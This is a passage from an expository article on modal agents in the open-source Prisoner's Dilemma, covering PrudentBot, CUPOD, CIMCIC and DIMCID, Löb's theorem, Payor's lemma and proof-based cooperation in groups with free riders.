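A computer can carry out the whole procedure. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, wrote a program that takes two modal agents and computes what they do. According to *A primer on provability logic*, it was fast enough to check the examples in the paper. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete and can be much harder, but the formulas in these matches are short and have no free variables. In 2026 A. M. Berns published ModalAgents, a library that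 formalises modal agents in Lean. Duclaux and colleagues note that the library puts no limit on the length of the agents' proofs.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, even though it may seem decent, because many things that deserve no such consideration can act as CooperateBot. Their deliberately silly example is someone with a cold who goes out and infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

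Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally. PA+1 proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then φ", so both conditions can be written with the same □:

[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

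PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot.

The match of **PrudentBot against FairBot** has three unknowns. Let a be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", b "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot" and c "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". Let t stand for ¬□⊥→¬c, the sentence "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot". The equations are

- a ↔ □b ∧ □t
- b ↔ □a
- c ↔ □⊥

and the levels are as follows:

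| Level | □⊥ | FairBot against DefectBot (c) | t | □t | □a | □b | PrudentBot (a) | FairBot (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | D | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | D | true | true | true | true | C | C |

At level 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, but t is still true because its "if" part, that PA is consistent, is false there. From level 1 on, t is true because FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore cooperate with each other at every level, and PA proves that they do. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself. Like FairBot, the copy cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, so it passes the test too.

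In the match of **PrudentBot against CooperateBot**, the first condition always holds. The sentence t is now "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot":

| Level | □⊥ | t | □t | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | false | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | false | D | C |

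PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Its action is the same at levels 0 and 1, but we can't stop computing the table there because the value of □⊥ changes at level 1. The action settles only at level 2, so proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

The second condition may look as if it could use PA like the first. The equation for a then becomes a ↔ □b ∧ □¬c, while those for b and c stay the same. The match of **this variant against FairBot** ends differently:

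| Level | FairBot against DefectBot (c) | □¬c | □a | □b | Variant (a) | FairBot (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | false | true | true | D | C |
| 2 | D | false | false | true | D | D |
| 3 | D | false | false | false | D | D |

By level 3 every box is false, so no values can change after that, and both agents defect. The variant fails because PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

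The same problem arises with every modal agent, not only FairBot. At level 0 every box is true, whoever the opponent is, so a modal agent takes the same action there against everyone. Any sentence PA proves must hold at level 0, so PA cannot prove both that a modal agent cooperates with the variant and that it defects against DefectBot. The variant cooperates only if it finds both proofs, so it defects against every modal agent, including its own copy. A sentence proved in PA+1 only has to hold from level 1 up, so with PA+1 the two requirements can both be met.

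Using a still stronger system for the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. One example is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Against DefectBot, this FairBot cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 on, so PA+2 proves that it defects but PA+1 does not. The original PrudentBot and this FairBot therefore defect against each other, but they cooperate if PrudentBot uses PA+2 for its second condition. PrudentBot remains unexploitable either way, because the first condition still requires a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program limited to short proofs cannot move to a stronger system in this way and can only raise its length limit.

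### Agents that consult no third party

PrudentBot uses DefectBot as a test case. Barasz and colleagues first found this inelegant, then proved that no agent of rank 0 can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does.

Let X be an agent of rank 0, with the formula φ(p), where p is "the opponent cooperates with X". FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so mutual cooperation gives line 1. PA then proves all of these lines:

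1. [X(FairBot) = C], by assumption.
2. □[X(FairBot) = C], by necessitation.
3. [FairBot(X) = C], by FairBot's rule.
4. φ([FairBot(X) = C]) ↔ φ(⊤), because PA has proved that FairBot cooperates.
5. φ(⊤), from lines 1 and 4, since X(FairBot) is given by φ([FairBot(X) = C]).
6. [X(CooperateBot) = C], because CooperateBot's action is ⊤.

X bases its decision only on its opponent's action towards X. PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with X, so no formula about the provability of that action can distinguish them. PrudentBot distinguishes them by their actions towards DefectBot.

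The theorem concerns mutual cooperation. A rank-0 agent can defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot if FairBot doesn't have to cooperate in return. One such agent cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It always defects against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, it defects at levels 0 and 1 and cooperates from level 2 on, while FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, so FairBot exploits it.

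Nor does the theorem stop a rank-0 agent from cooperating with its own copy and defecting against CooperateBot. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent with these properties that uses a weak and a strong proof system and never refers to a third party. One simple rule that works is to cooperate if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates but PA does not:

x ↔ □(¬□⊥→x) ∧ ¬□x,

where x is the action of each of two identical copies.

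| Level | □(¬□⊥→x) | □x | Each copy (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D |
| 1 | true | false | C |
| 2 | true | false | C |

The copies cooperate from level 1 on, so PA+1 proves that they cooperate and PA does not, as the rule requires. The agent defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. If PA+1 is sound, no opponent can exploit the agent. But the agent and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other, as the theorem implies. A designer can therefore avoid third parties by giving up cooperation with FairBot.

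### Which problems fit

A decision problem fits this method if it has finitely many yes-or-no choices, each determined by a fully modalized formula. The payoffs matter only for choosing the formulas and judging the outcome, not for computing it. No formula gives a modal agent that does best against every opponent.

The agents must also respond only to behaviour. Call two opponents behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent Z, PA proves that they take the same action against Z. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent takes the same action against any two such opponents. This is because its formula refers only to the opponents' actions, and replacing a statement with a provably equivalent one, even inside a □, does not change the formula's value.

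**CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent.** A program can have an extra blank line in its code and still behave exactly as CliqueBot does, cooperating only with the original CliqueBot text. The two programs are behaviourally equivalent, but CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the version with the blank line, which no modal agent could do.

The same argument excludes other programs that react to code. One program studied by Duclaux and colleagues cooperates with everyone except one opponent, which it identifies by its exact text. No modal formula describes that rule, even though the program is simple and its action is easy to predict. Analyzing such a program requires reasoning about the code directly.

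Rules that refer to all possible opponents do not fit either. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates with Y if and only if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. "Unexploitable" is a claim about every program Y might meet, so no finite list of equations expresses it. They left open whether agents whose rules combine □ with "for all" can be studied tractably.

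The chocolate model has this difficulty too, since a winner might accept any of infinitely many programs. Payor's definition of good\* meets the requirement about boxes but still contains the phrase "for every Y that X accepts". If the possible successors came from a finite list of programs with modal acceptance rules, that phrase would become a finite number of conditions, and the level calculation would apply. Slepnev and Payor had to argue by hand in the unrestricted problem.

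Some infinite families of agents are borderline cases. The definition of rank does not allow an endless chain of agents, each referring to another. The forum post *infinite modal combat some observations* reports an earlier proof that certain such agents, called ProcrastinationBots, cooperate with each other. The post extends this result to a wider class but shows that it fails in the most general case.

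## Choosing the statement to prove

Working out what agents do is routine once their rules are written as formulas. Choosing the formulas is harder, because rules that sound equally sensible in English can lead to opposite actions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies four rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent searches for a proof of one sentence. If it finds a proof, it takes the action in the third column; otherwise it takes the other action. In the formulas, x means that the agent cooperates and y means that its opponent does.

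| Agent | Searches for a proof that | Action on finding one | Formula | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | the opponent cooperates | C | x ↔ □y | both cooperate |
| CUPOD | the opponent defects | D | x ↔ ¬□¬y | both defect |
| CIMCIC | if the agent cooperates, so does the opponent | C | x ↔ □(x→y) | both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if the agent cooperates, the opponent defects | D | x ↔ ¬□(x→¬y) | both defect |

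CUPOD stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", CIMCIC for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation" and DIMCID for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection". In the 2022 paper, all four search only proofs up to some length k. The formulas describe versions without this limit, which are easier to analyse. The results in the last column also hold for the limited versions once k is large enough, by a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

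### Why two CUPODs defect

CUPOD looks like the more generous counterpart of FairBot. It defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so if the proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. FairBot has the opposite guarantee, that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers conclude that CUPOD should reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot.

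Two CUPODs defect against each other. Let d be the sentence "CUPOD defects against its copy". If d has a proof, CUPOD finds it and defects, and PA can verify this from CUPOD's code. So PA ⊢ □d→d, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ d. Each copy therefore finds a proof of d and defects. For two CUPODs with different source code, the five-line argument about FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ works with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

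Löb's theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When either agent plays a copy of itself, it finds the proof, so what it would do without one makes no difference.

Critch and colleagues described FairBot to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and gave them around five minutes to discuss in small groups what it does against its copy. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and FairBot would defect. Their usual reason was that there seemed to be an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The same reasoning would suggest that two CUPODs cooperate.

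The paper also applies the result to human institutions that let each other inspect their procedures. Two institutions might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict it. If each is ready to defect as soon as it confidently predicts defection, then revealing their procedures could lead both to predict defection and therefore defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution should replace CUPOD-like policies with FairBot-like ones before it reveals its procedures. The theorem covers only programs that search for proofs, so this advice depends on how closely institutions resemble such programs.

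### CIMCIC: cooperating on a conditional

FairBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas CIMCIC needs only a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. Two CIMCICs might seem likely to end in a stand-off, where each would cooperate if the other did but neither goes first.

CIMCIC cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the same sentence x describes both agents' cooperation, so the statement it has to prove is the tautology "if x then x". Two CIMCICs with different source code also cooperate, but the proof needs Löb's theorem. Let a and b be the statements that the first and second agents cooperate. A proof of a∧b yields proofs of both a→b and b→a, which make both agents cooperate. PA therefore proves □(a∧b)→(a∧b), and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves a∧b.

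CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot. Critch and colleagues prove this with Löb's theorem, but Payor found a proof that avoids it, in the post *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*. Let a now be "CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot" and b "FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □(a→b) → □□(a→b), by internal necessitation.
2. □□(a→b) → □a, because PA proves □(a→b)→a from CIMCIC's rule.
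3. a → □a, from lines 1 and 2, since CIMCIC cooperates only if □(a→b).
4. □a → b, by FairBot's rule.
5. a → b, from lines 3 and 4.
6. a, because line 5 is the sentence CIMCIC searches for.
7. b, from lines 5 and 6.

Lines 1 to 3 hold for any opponent. Let b be the statement that the opponent cooperates. If CIMCIC cooperates, then □(a→b) holds by its rule and □a holds by line 3, so □b holds too. Conversely, a proof of b gives a proof of a→b, so □b makes CIMCIC cooperate. PA therefore proves a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's equation. Such equations have only one solution, so CIMCIC and FairBot get the same results against every modal agent. Without a limit on proofs, CIMCIC's apparently weaker condition gains it nothing against these opponents. A program that recognises FairBot by its exact text can still treat the two differently.

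Payor nevertheless considers a→b the wrong sentence to try to prove. Line 3 holds only because CIMCIC never cooperates without a proof. If the agent could also cooperate for some other reason, line 3 would fail, although this shouldn't matter when the agent does have a proof. Payor instead proposes searching for a proof of □a→b, "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then you cooperate". When the opponent is FairBot, this sentence is FairBot's rule, so the agent can prove it directly from FairBot's code. The agent then cooperates, and since PA can prove that it does, FairBot cooperates too.

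### DIMCID: a condition that proves itself

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID to pre-empt exploitation by defecting if its cooperation would be met with defection. They proved that two DIMCIDs defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD. They also set an exercise, marked "easy", to find what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. Their answer was that both cooperate, which seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

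The answer is wrong. Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID defects against every program, given a large enough proof limit. For the version without a limit, let d be "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and e "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID's rule is then d ↔ □(¬d→e), and PA proves:

1. d → (¬d→e), by propositional logic.
2. □d → □(¬d→e), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
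3. □(¬d→e) → d, by DIMCID's rule.
4. □d → d, from lines 2 and 3.
5. d, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

The argument uses no information about e. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID finds a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects", which is true only because DIMCID does not cooperate. The earlier proof about two DIMCIDs assumed there was a proof that both defect, but a proof that one of them defects would have been enough.

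This result also determines the outcome of DIMCID against FairBot, which the 2022 paper had left open. DIMCID defects, so the statement FairBot tries to prove, that DIMCID cooperates with it, is false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so FairBot defects too.

DIMCID's mistake can occur in any rule of the form "do the action if 'if A then B' is provable". Let p be the sentence "the agent does the action", and suppose PA can prove that doing it makes A false. A proof of p then yields a proof of ¬A, and hence of "if A then B" for any B, which makes the agent do the action. So PA proves □p→p and, by Löb's theorem, p. The agent therefore does the action regardless of what B is.

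A designer can test a conditional rule first by asking what happens to the "if" part when the agent acts on the proof. If acting makes the "if" part false, the conditional is provable whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC passes this test because it acts on its proof by cooperating, which makes its "if" part true. If PA is sound, the conditional it proved is also true, so the opponent cooperates and CIMCIC cannot be exploited.

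There are four ways to combine the action with an "if" part about the agent's own choice:

| | "If I cooperate, …" | "If I defect, …" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate on finding a proof** | acting makes the "if" part true (CIMCIC) | acting makes it false, so the agent always cooperates |
| **Defect on finding a proof** | acting makes the "if" part false, so the agent always defects (DIMCID) | acting makes it true (DIMDID) |

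Duclaux and colleagues added DIMDID, which defects if it proves "if I defect, you defect". It is the true mirror image of CIMCIC, and the argument that reduced CIMCIC to FairBot reduces DIMDID to CUPOD. The rule in the top right cell is to cooperate if it is provable that "if I defect, you defect". An agent that searches for this proof cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, because its own cooperation makes the conditional vacuously true. This differs from ordinary deterrence, which the rule resembles in English, where an agent cooperates to avoid retaliation.

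The naive rule in the chocolate model failed for the same reason, since accepting a bad successor makes X a loser, and the condition "if X is a winner" is then false. An agent that compares its possible actions by proving what each would lead to risks the same kind of error about the actions it doesn't take.

The problem comes from reading "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. DIMCID was meant to check what the opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated, and a proof that DIMCID defects doesn't show this. FairBot's unconditional sentence is enough to protect against exploitation, because FairBot already defects when it has no proof.

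### FairBot against CUPOD

FairBot against CUPOD is harder to analyze than either agent against its copy, because FairBot cooperates when it finds the proof it searches for, while CUPOD defects. There is no single outcome that both would bring about if they proved it, so there is no obvious statement to use in Löb's theorem.

Without a limit on proofs, the level calculation determines how FairBot and CUPOD act toward each other. Let f be the statement "FairBot cooperates with CUPOD" and c the statement "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot". Then f ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬f.

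| Level | □c | □¬f | FairBot (f) | CUPOD (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so with the usual payoffs FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. CUPOD cooperates only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails without proving its own consistency. FairBot therefore never finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates. For the same reason, CUPOD never finds a proof that FairBot defects.

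This explanation fails when both agents can search only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many such proofs, so when a search finds nothing, PA can prove that it finds nothing. If that proof fit within k symbols, FairBot(k) would find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome was still (D, C), with FairBot's action first, but listed it as an open problem.

They had considered an argument from symmetry. Swapping C and D in FairBot's code gives CUPOD, so the two ought to take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only (D, C), where FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The argument fails because swapping C and D in the agents' code does not swap them in the proof checker that both agents use. If the checker treats the two actions differently, a proof search might succeed while the same search with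 C and D swapped fails.

Duclaux and colleagues made the symmetry argument work by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They call the operation of exchanging C and D transposition. To transpose a program is to exchange the actions everywhere in its code, including in the sentences it tries to prove. The argument then has four steps:

1. A sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if its transposed version does, because transposing every line of a proof gives another proof of the same length.
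2. If two programs are both transposed, each search succeeds exactly when the original search did. The transposed programs therefore take the opposite actions to the originals.
3. Transposing FairBot(k) gives CUPOD(k), and transposing CUPOD(k) gives FairBot(k). The new match is the old one with the players in reverse order, so by step 2 CUPOD(k) does the opposite of what FairBot(k) does.
4. The outcome is therefore (C, D) or (D, C). FairBot is unexploitable, which rules out (C, D).

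So FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates at every limit k, including small ones. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem or any estimate of proof length. Since FairBot(k) defects, the true sentence "CUPOD(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" has no proof of k symbols or fewer, for any k.

The argument needs several things from the proof system:

- **The axioms must stay the same under the exchange.** Suppose arithmetic represents cooperation by 1 and defection by 0. Then "C = D + 1" is a theorem, but exchanging the letters makes it false. Duclaux and colleagues instead add two new symbols to PA, one for each action, with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom does not specify which is which.
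- **Proof length must not depend on which symbols occur.** Their measure counts every symbol as one, and they include the axiom in both orders so that a transposed proof needs no extra step.
- **The names of programs must transpose correctly.** A sentence about FairBot normally refers to it by a code number. Exchanging the action symbols leaves a number unchanged, so the new sentence would still be about FairBot when it should be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each name from the smaller of the two programs' code numbers together with the action symbols. Exchanging the symbols turns the name of one program into the name of the other.
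- **The system must be sound.** Step 4 relies on this, because a FairBot that could prove falsehoods might cooperate with a defector.

The two agents must also have the same limit, since CUPOD(k) is the mirror image only of FairBot(k). Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument in Lean. Their theorem is about this proof system, so the conjecture needs a different proof for systems without the symmetry.

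Transposition also derives mutual defection between two CUPODs from mutual cooperation between two FairBots, without using Löb's theorem again. It further shows that CIMCIC and DIMDID take opposite actions against each other. Since CIMCIC is unexploitable, it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

The method does not apply to CIMCIC against CUPOD, because neither is the mirror image of the other. Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC behaves like FairBot, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. With a limit of k symbols, Critch and colleagues could rule out only the case in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that which of the other three outcomes occurs depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

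## Extending cooperation to groups

To cooperate with a single opponent, a FairBot only has to prove that the opponent cooperates. In a group of five, it could require a proof that all four others cooperate, that at least three do, or that one particular ally does. Many such rules lead the whole group to cooperate, by nearly the same argument as for two players, but these rules respond very differently to a defector.

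### Conditions about the other members

Suppose that each of n agents can cooperate or defect, and let aᵢ be the statement that agent i cooperates. Agent i has a condition gᵢ about which of the others cooperate, and it cooperates if and only if PA proves that the condition holds: aᵢ ↔ □gᵢ. Let E be "everyone cooperates". If universal cooperation would satisfy every agent's condition, PA proves each of these lines:

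1. E → gᵢ for every agent i, by assumption.
2. □E → □gᵢ, by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □E → aᵢ, by agent i's rule.
4. □E → E, because line 3 holds for every agent.
5. E, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

The forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to games with any number of players and uses the case where each agent needs a proof about all the others. No published source seems to state the general version, but it takes only these five lines.

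They don't apply if the group contains a DefectBot, or an agent whose condition fails even when everyone cooperates. The level calculation still gives the outcome, and is simple if extra cooperation never makes a condition false. At level 0 every box is true, so everyone except the DefectBots cooperates. A box that has turned false stays false, so an agent that stops cooperating never starts again. Since lower levels have at least as many cooperators, a condition that holds at one level also holds at every level below it. So the agents who cooperate at each new level are exactly those whose conditions held at the level before.

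The process stops after at most n rounds of dropping out. Every remaining cooperator's condition then holds, and the condition of each agent that dropped out fails, so the actions are a fixed point of the agents' conditions even with the boxes removed.

There may be several such fixed points, and the agents reach the most cooperative one. If cooperation by a set of agents is enough to satisfy all its members' conditions, none of them ever stops cooperating. They all cooperate at level 0, and their conditions hold as long as they keep cooperating, because additional cooperators never cause a condition to fail.

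This can fail if more cooperation makes a condition false. Suppose two housemates will each do a chore exactly when PA proves that the other won't, so a ↔ □¬b and b ↔ □¬a. Both do it at level 0, and neither does from level 1 on. The chore stays undone because PA can't prove that either housemate won't do it, even though this is true.

Cooperating in groups is harder for programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program runs two others, which each run two more, the simulations can multiply without end.

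### Five players and one defector

Suppose five players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or contribute to a public good. Each unit contributed is worth 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. Everyone gets 2 if all five contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who keeps the money while the other four contribute gets 2.6, and the contributors get 1.6 each.

Let player i contribute if and only if PA proves that at least tᵢ others do. With thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, all five contribute, since universal contribution satisfies every threshold. Now replace the fifth player with DefectBot (C means "contribute"):

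| Level | Player 1 (t = 1) | Player 2 (t = 2) | Player 3 (t = 3) | Player 4 (t = 4) | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 1 | C | C | C | D | D |
| 2 | C | C | D | D | D |
| 3 | C | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | D | D | D | D |

Player 4 needs four other contributors and there are only three other players, so it defects. That leaves player 3 with two others when it needs three, and so on until nobody contributes. Even player 1, which needs only one other contributor, defects because the other three already have. PA+1 proves that player 4 defects, but it takes PA+4 to prove that player 1 does.

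If every threshold is 3 instead, the four remaining players each have three other contributors, so they all keep contributing at every level. DefectBot gets 2.6 without contributing. With a second defector, the remaining three players would each have only two other contributors, so they would all stop contributing.

The same calculation for any common threshold shows how much free riding the group puts up with before it collapses:

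| Everyone's threshold | Most defectors the group can survive | Each contributor then gets | Each defector then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If PA is sound, a player with threshold t never contributes unless at least t others do. A threshold of 2 is enough to guarantee that a player who contributes does better than if nobody contributed, but others can still benefit without contributing. A player loses by abandoning full cooperation only when thresholds are 4, in which case it gets 1 instead of 2. But with thresholds that high, a single program that is faulty or that PA cannot analyse ends cooperation for everyone. With thresholds of 3, cooperation survives one such program, but each player would gain by being the only one to defect. If two defect, all five get 1.

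Not every player has to be strict. In *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, Reischmann (2015) gives an example with these payoffs in which three players contribute only if everyone does and two contribute unconditionally. Nobody gains by withdrawing. If one strict player withdraws, the other two do too, and each of the three gets 1.8 instead of 2. The two unconditional contributors bear the risk, because they would then get only 0.8 each.

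Reischmann's players send offers to a central mechanism instead of searching for proofs. Each offer has the form "I will contribute if at least k of us do", where k includes the player making the offer. The mechanism picks the highest level of contribution consistent with all the offers. This is again the most cooperative fixed point, with k equal to t+1. The proof-searching programs reach it without a central mechanism, but they have to read each other's code. Reischmann also lets players revise their offers over many rounds, assuming that they avoid offers others could exploit. With five players and these payoffs, the outcomes that can last have three, four or five contributors, so even careful players may end up supporting a free rider.

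### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on an auxiliary sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a proof could do without it and listed this as an open problem. James Payor then found a different result that needs no such sentence and can replace Löb's theorem in many proofs of cooperation.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x→x)→x, then PA ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x→x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it verifies its own trustworthiness. PA then proves:

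1. x → (□x→x), a tautology. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x→x), by necessitation and distribution from line 1. If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. □(□x→x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x→x), by necessitation from line 4. It is verifiably trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

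Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the theorem would give x immediately. Payor's stronger assumption makes the theorem unnecessary, because line 5 proves the antecedent of line 3. The lemma is therefore not a new proof of Löb's theorem, and it doesn't settle the 2022 conjecture.

### Critch's group theorem

Critch introduced the lemma in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, where he used it to prove that a group cooperates. He stated the theorem for three agents, which may use different proof systems as long as each system extends PA. Let A, B and C be the statements that they cooperate, let E be A∧B∧C, and write ■φ for "all three systems prove φ". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves ■E→E, the statement that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. PA proves:

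1. ■(■E→E) → A∧B∧C, by combining the three agents' rules.
2. ■(■E→E) → E, by the definition of E.
3. E, by Payor's lemma with ■ in place of □.

The lemma applies because ■ obeys necessitation and distribution if all three systems do. A commenter on a later post compared the agents' rule to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay only if enough others sign. Signing is an easier decision than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project is funded.

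Critch describes the proof as roughly three times shorter than one that starts by proving Löb's theorem, with about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. But the 6 lines cover only the proof of the lemma, and applying it to the group takes 3 more, for a total of 9. By the same count, the longer proof takes 17 lines, 12 for Löb's theorem and 5 for the group argument, so the saving is closer to half. The shorter proof saves nothing for someone who already accepts Löb's theorem, but it may help a program that has to write out a complete proof within a length limit.

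If all the agents use PA, the new rule is equivalent to demanding a proof that everyone cooperates, as Demski (2025) explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, even though it looks more trusting. One direction, □E → □(□E→E), is line 2 of the proof of Payor's lemma. The other, □(□E→E) → □E, is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. So an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves □E→E behaves like one that cooperates exactly when PA proves E.

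Including the agent's own action in E makes no difference. As long as all the others cooperate at every lower level, the agent does too, so its rule amounts to requiring a proof that all the others cooperate. In the five-player example, every such agent has a threshold of 4, so one DefectBot makes them all defect.

PA cannot prove □E→E vacuously. The statement is true whenever E has no proof, but PA cannot prove that E has no proof without also proving its own consistency. If PA is sound and the agents cooperate only when Critch's condition is met, nobody can exploit them.

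The argument from Payor's lemma still has shorter proofs and works in weaker logics. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma needs only necessitation and distribution, and Demski considers it a better candidate than Löb's theorem for agents that reason with probabilities. The equivalence of the two rules depends on Löb's theorem, so they can differ in a logic without it. Nobody has yet checked the group theorem in the Lean framework of Duclaux and colleagues, which covers only two-player games.

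### Payor's other constructions

In March 2023 Payor followed Critch's post with *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. It extends Payor's two-player rule, which searches for a proof of □a→b, to larger groups. In a group of three, each agent looks for a proof that if it provably cooperates, both others do:

- A ← □(□A→B∧C)
- B ← □(□B→A∧C)
- C ← □(□C→A∧B)

The arrows point left because the proof needs only these sufficient conditions. Payor sketches an induction that removes one agent at a time. Written out for three agents, PA proves:

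1. □B∧□C → A, because proofs of B and C yield a proof of □A→B∧C.
2. □C → □(□B→A), by boxing line 1 and using □C→□□C.
3. □C → B, from line 2 and the second rule, since a proof of C also yields a proof of □B→C.
4. □C → □B, by boxing line 3 and using □C→□□C.
5. □C → A∧B, from lines 1, 3 and 4.
6. C, because line 5 is the sentence the third agent searches for.
7. A∧B, from lines 5 and 6, since the proof of C gives □C.

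The argument uses internal necessitation, which Payor's lemma does not, and it gets longer with each additional agent.

Payor finds it cleaner for the group to agree on a shared process or leader, X. Every member cooperates if PA proves that X activates, and X activates if and only if PA proves that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate:

- A ← □X, B ← □X and C ← □X
- X ↔ □(□X→A∧B∧C)

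PA proves □X→A∧B∧C directly from the members' rules. X therefore activates, PA proves that X activates, and every member cooperates. The proof stays this short however many members there are.

But the members no longer check each other. If X activates after a bad check, they cooperate anyway, and Payor warns that this arrangement can be manipulated. He does not clearly prefer this arrangement to the version in which everyone does their own checking. For human groups, he suggests a compromise in which a few leaders reason in ways the others can follow, and members raise the alarm when they can't.

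These constructions still require a choice between robustness and protection. If the arrows run both ways, the argument that reduced CIMCIC to FairBot shows that an agent in the first construction cooperates exactly when PA proves that all the others do. (*Is there only one FairBot?* notes the same equivalence for two players.) The leader also requires unanimity, though a designer could have X require only that at least four of five members cooperate. Cooperation would then survive one defector, who would free-ride as before.

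Payor had hoped his method would give results that Löb's theorem does not, but while writing the post he noticed that it also proves the theorem. Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ→φ, and let X be a sentence for which PA proves X ↔ □(X→φ). If X holds, then so does □X, by internal necessitation. Together with □(X→φ), this gives □φ, and hence φ. So PA proves X→φ. It therefore proves □(X→φ), which is equivalent to X, and so it proves φ. The proof is short, but it again relies on an artificial self-referential sentence. Payor later added that he thought his constructions were in some way better founded than the Löbian approach, though he could not explain how.

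### Coalitions of defectors

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching programs alone, but several players might still gain by switching together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can make its members better off by switching together. According to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a FairBot and a PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

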